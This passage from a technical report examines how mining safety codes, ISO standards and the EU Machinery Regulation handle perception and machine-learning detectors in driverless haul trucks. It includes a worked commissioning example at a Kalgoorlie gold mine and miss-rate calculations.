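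Published official findings from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) records an empty autonomous haul truck that veered in September 2025. The notice is too brief to establish whether positioning, traction or something else was the cause. A handful of serious incidents also cannot show what share of all failures comes from perception.

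### What the mining codes ask about perception

Western Australia has a code specifically for driverless mining. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) says that the controls should make a driverless operation at least as safe as a staffed one, even if the machines lose contact with the control system. The state replaced the underlying safety law in March 2022, but the government's business-licence service, ABLIS, still lists the code. A mine may use another method that is at least as safe, and a court may use the code as evidence of what the industry knew about a hazard.

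*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, covers mine traffic in general. Under the code, mine roads are a principal mining hazard, meaning one with a reasonable potential to kill several people. The operator must have a plan for managing this hazard, with controls that eliminate or reduce encounters between vehicles and pedestrians.

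The main international standard for these machines is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019). It covers the machines and their supporting systems, including hardware, software and site infrastructure. ISO reviewed it in 2024 and kept it unchanged. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) provides the industry's own advice, which is voluntary.

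| Document | Perception | Changed conditions | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 17757 | defines it as sensors that detect, locate and recognise features of interest | covers the whole life cycle of machine and system | not singled out in the scope |
| Global Mining Guidelines Group | gives obstruction detection and collision avoidance as examples of safety functions | impact analysis, revised tests and a way to restore the old version | explicitly excluded |
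| Department of Mines and Petroleum | names it as one layer of protection | record changes to a work area before switching between staffed and driverless operation | no specific requirements |
| NSW Resources Regulator | assess detection of machines, people and obstacles | assess changes in weather, hardware, software and use | not mentioned |

None of the three guidance documents sets a tolerable miss rate. This is reasonable because they cover many kinds of mine, and the tolerable rate depends on how well each site keeps people out. But an operator could follow their advice without measuring how often the trucks fail to detect a person.

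The most surprising exclusion is in the Global Mining Guidelines Group's guideline, which treats obstruction detection as a safety function but leaves out both machine learning and decisions that algorithms derive from sensor data. It refers readers elsewhere for those topics, and its recommended resources include UL 4600 and the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems. An operator who wants a safety case for a learned detector therefore has to combine the mining guideline with methods from outside mining.

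Other parts of the guideline help with distribution shift. It warns that suppliers may assume a technology that works elsewhere will also work in mining. It also recommends two safety cases. The supplier argues that the product is safe within stated limits, and the operator argues that it is safe at this particular mine. The operator logs the assumptions behind the hazard analysis and checks them against operating data. If people on foot are more common than assumed, the operator has to lower the detector's permitted miss rate.

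The two Australian regulators address changed conditions more practically. Western Australia's 2015 code lists the risk of failing to turn a "virtual intersection" into a real one, as happened in the water-cart collision. It also recommends that each test be traceable to a system version, so an operator can tell whether a test was run on the detector now in the trucks or on the one before retraining.

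In New South Wales, the risk assessment has to consider pedestrians whether or not they are allowed to be there, so an operator cannot ignore an untagged person on the grounds that a rule forbids entry. The NSW Resources Regulator also warns that operators may be tempted to extend driverless operation without a new risk assessment. For example, a detector that was adequate on a closed haul road might be inadequate at a workshop entrance, where far more people depend on it.

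### When the machine works but the detector does not

The ISO 19014 series sets out how reliable a machine's safety controls must be. Engineers analyse the risk to decide what performance level each function requires. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), the second edition of Part 2, covers how to evaluate the level achieved. According to BSI, Part 5 lists the required levels for common functions and machine types.

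These levels cover faults in the control system, such as a broken lidar cable, but not functional insufficiencies, such as a working network that classifies a person as part of a dust cloud.

Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025), in *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, propose closing this gap for haulage by adapting ISO 21448, the road standard for functional insufficiencies. They would combine it with ISO 19014 and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, in one programme of verification and testing. The programme would identify hazardous scenarios, estimate their risks and check that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers would still have to replace ISO 21448's road assumptions, such as who is likely to be in front of the vehicle and how hard it can brake.

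A formal standard with the same aim, ISO's draft of ISO 6135, *Earth moving machinery*, entered committee consultation on 19 May 2026. It would cover functional insufficiencies from design to operation, and it would apply when somebody adapts an existing system for a new operational design domain (ODD). A supplier moving a detector from a coal mine to a gold mine might have to reconsider its safety evidence. The draft excludes machines that keep learning after development and machines made before the standard is published. The second exclusion could leave out many trucks now in service, and it is unclear how it would apply to an old truck with a new driverless kit.

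Until ISO publishes that standard, developers can use the more general ISO/TR 22100-5, in which ISO (2021) explains how to apply ordinary machinery risk assessment to machine learning. It is guidance and contains no test that a detector must pass.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon impose more requirements on some safety functions that use machine learning. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 according to its corrected text. It covers haul trucks built for use off public roads.

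Manufacturers can assess the safety of most machinery themselves, but they must involve an independent body if a safety function depends on a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A network that stops a truck when it detects people performs a safety function. Whether its behaviour is "self-evolving" is less clear if the developer trains the network and then freezes it before sale. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep changing in use, while on a broader reading training is enough, because nobody wrote the rules the network follows. Most detectors in service are probably frozen, so the narrow reading would let their manufacturers avoid the independent assessment.

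The regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving or autonomous behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. After a near miss with a person, investigators could use the data to check whether the detector had reported that person.

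Under the regulation, a driverless mobile machine can work in an enclosed zone with a protected perimeter, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both. A mine with a secure perimeter could rely less on detection, although staff who enter for inspections and repairs would still need protection. The regulation gives no numbers for this trade-off, unlike the risk breakdown above.

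The rules could also apply to retrofit suppliers. A company can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a used machine in a way that the maker did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Converting a staffed haul truck to drive itself could well count as such a modification.

### From survey to night shift

During commissioning, a mine uses these general requirements to decide whether driverless machines may run at its site. The sequence below combines the Australian and industry guidance with perception tests that a careful operator would add. The example is EACON's six-truck retrofit in the Havana Pit of a gold mine in the Kalgoorlie region. All details of the retrofit come from EACON.

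1. **Survey.** The mine checks its roads, gradients, map and radio coverage against the supplier's requirements. The developer records local dust, light, machines and work clothes, and looks for anything missing from the training data. EACON used trucks and haul roads that were already in service and prepared the site's infrastructure before driverless work began.

2. **Risk assessment.** The operator, supplier and workers list the ways in which a truck could hit a person or vehicle or leave the road. They assign controls to each and decide what the detector must achieve. Under Western Australia's 2015 code, adding driverless trucks to an existing mine is a substantial change that the operator has to describe in an addendum to its project management plan.

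3. **Isolated trials.** Engineers test the trucks in a separate, surveyed area with no production traffic. They check braking, remote stops, loss of radio contact and detection of people, using mannequins. EACON carried out safety tests and validated locally adapted features at another site, Mulgarrie.

4. **Supervised running.** A few trucks work with a person ready to take over. Engineers compare what that person saw with what the detector reported, and investigate every intervention. EACON's announcement does not describe this stage.

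5. **Day shift.** The trucks run without anyone on board, within the conditions tested. EACON announced this step at Havana Pit on 13 July 2026 and said that evaluation of the fleet's safety would continue.

6. **Night shift.** The operator repeats the relevant tests in darkness before extending the hours. In July, EACON was still training the site team for this step.

Supervised running and day shifts are good for finding frequent problems, such as needless stops, but not for testing how well the trucks detect people. Suppose six trucks each run 12 hours a day and someone enters a truck's path once per 10,000 truck-hours. Such an encounter would happen about every 139 days, and collecting 300 would take about 114 years. The operator therefore has to stage the encounters during the isolated trials, using mannequins in different clothes and positions, with varying amounts of dust.

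The operator needs to test perception separately in the dark, because cameras performed much worse on the mock-mine track when dust and darkness coincided, and good results from the day shift would not reveal such a drop. Lidar may lose less performance, but the operator has to measure this on the trucks it will use.

EACON also reports more than 2,500 automated trucks and 120 million kilometres across 30 projects. At an assumed average of 20 km/h, that is about 6 million truck-hours. Even with no collisions, this would be well short of the 30 million needed to show that the example mine meets its limit, and most of the distance comes from other sites. The figures are reasonable evidence that the company can keep trucks running, but the announcement includes no injury counts, test results or miss rates by which to judge the detector.

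If night tests showed that the detector missed 3% of people instead of 1%, the mine could still meet its limit by cutting the encounters that only the detector can resolve from 10 to about 3 per million truck-hours. For example, it could ban people on foot from the haul road whenever trucks are running. It would then have to use gate records and patrols to check that the ban works, because the trucks' logs would not include the people their detectors missed.
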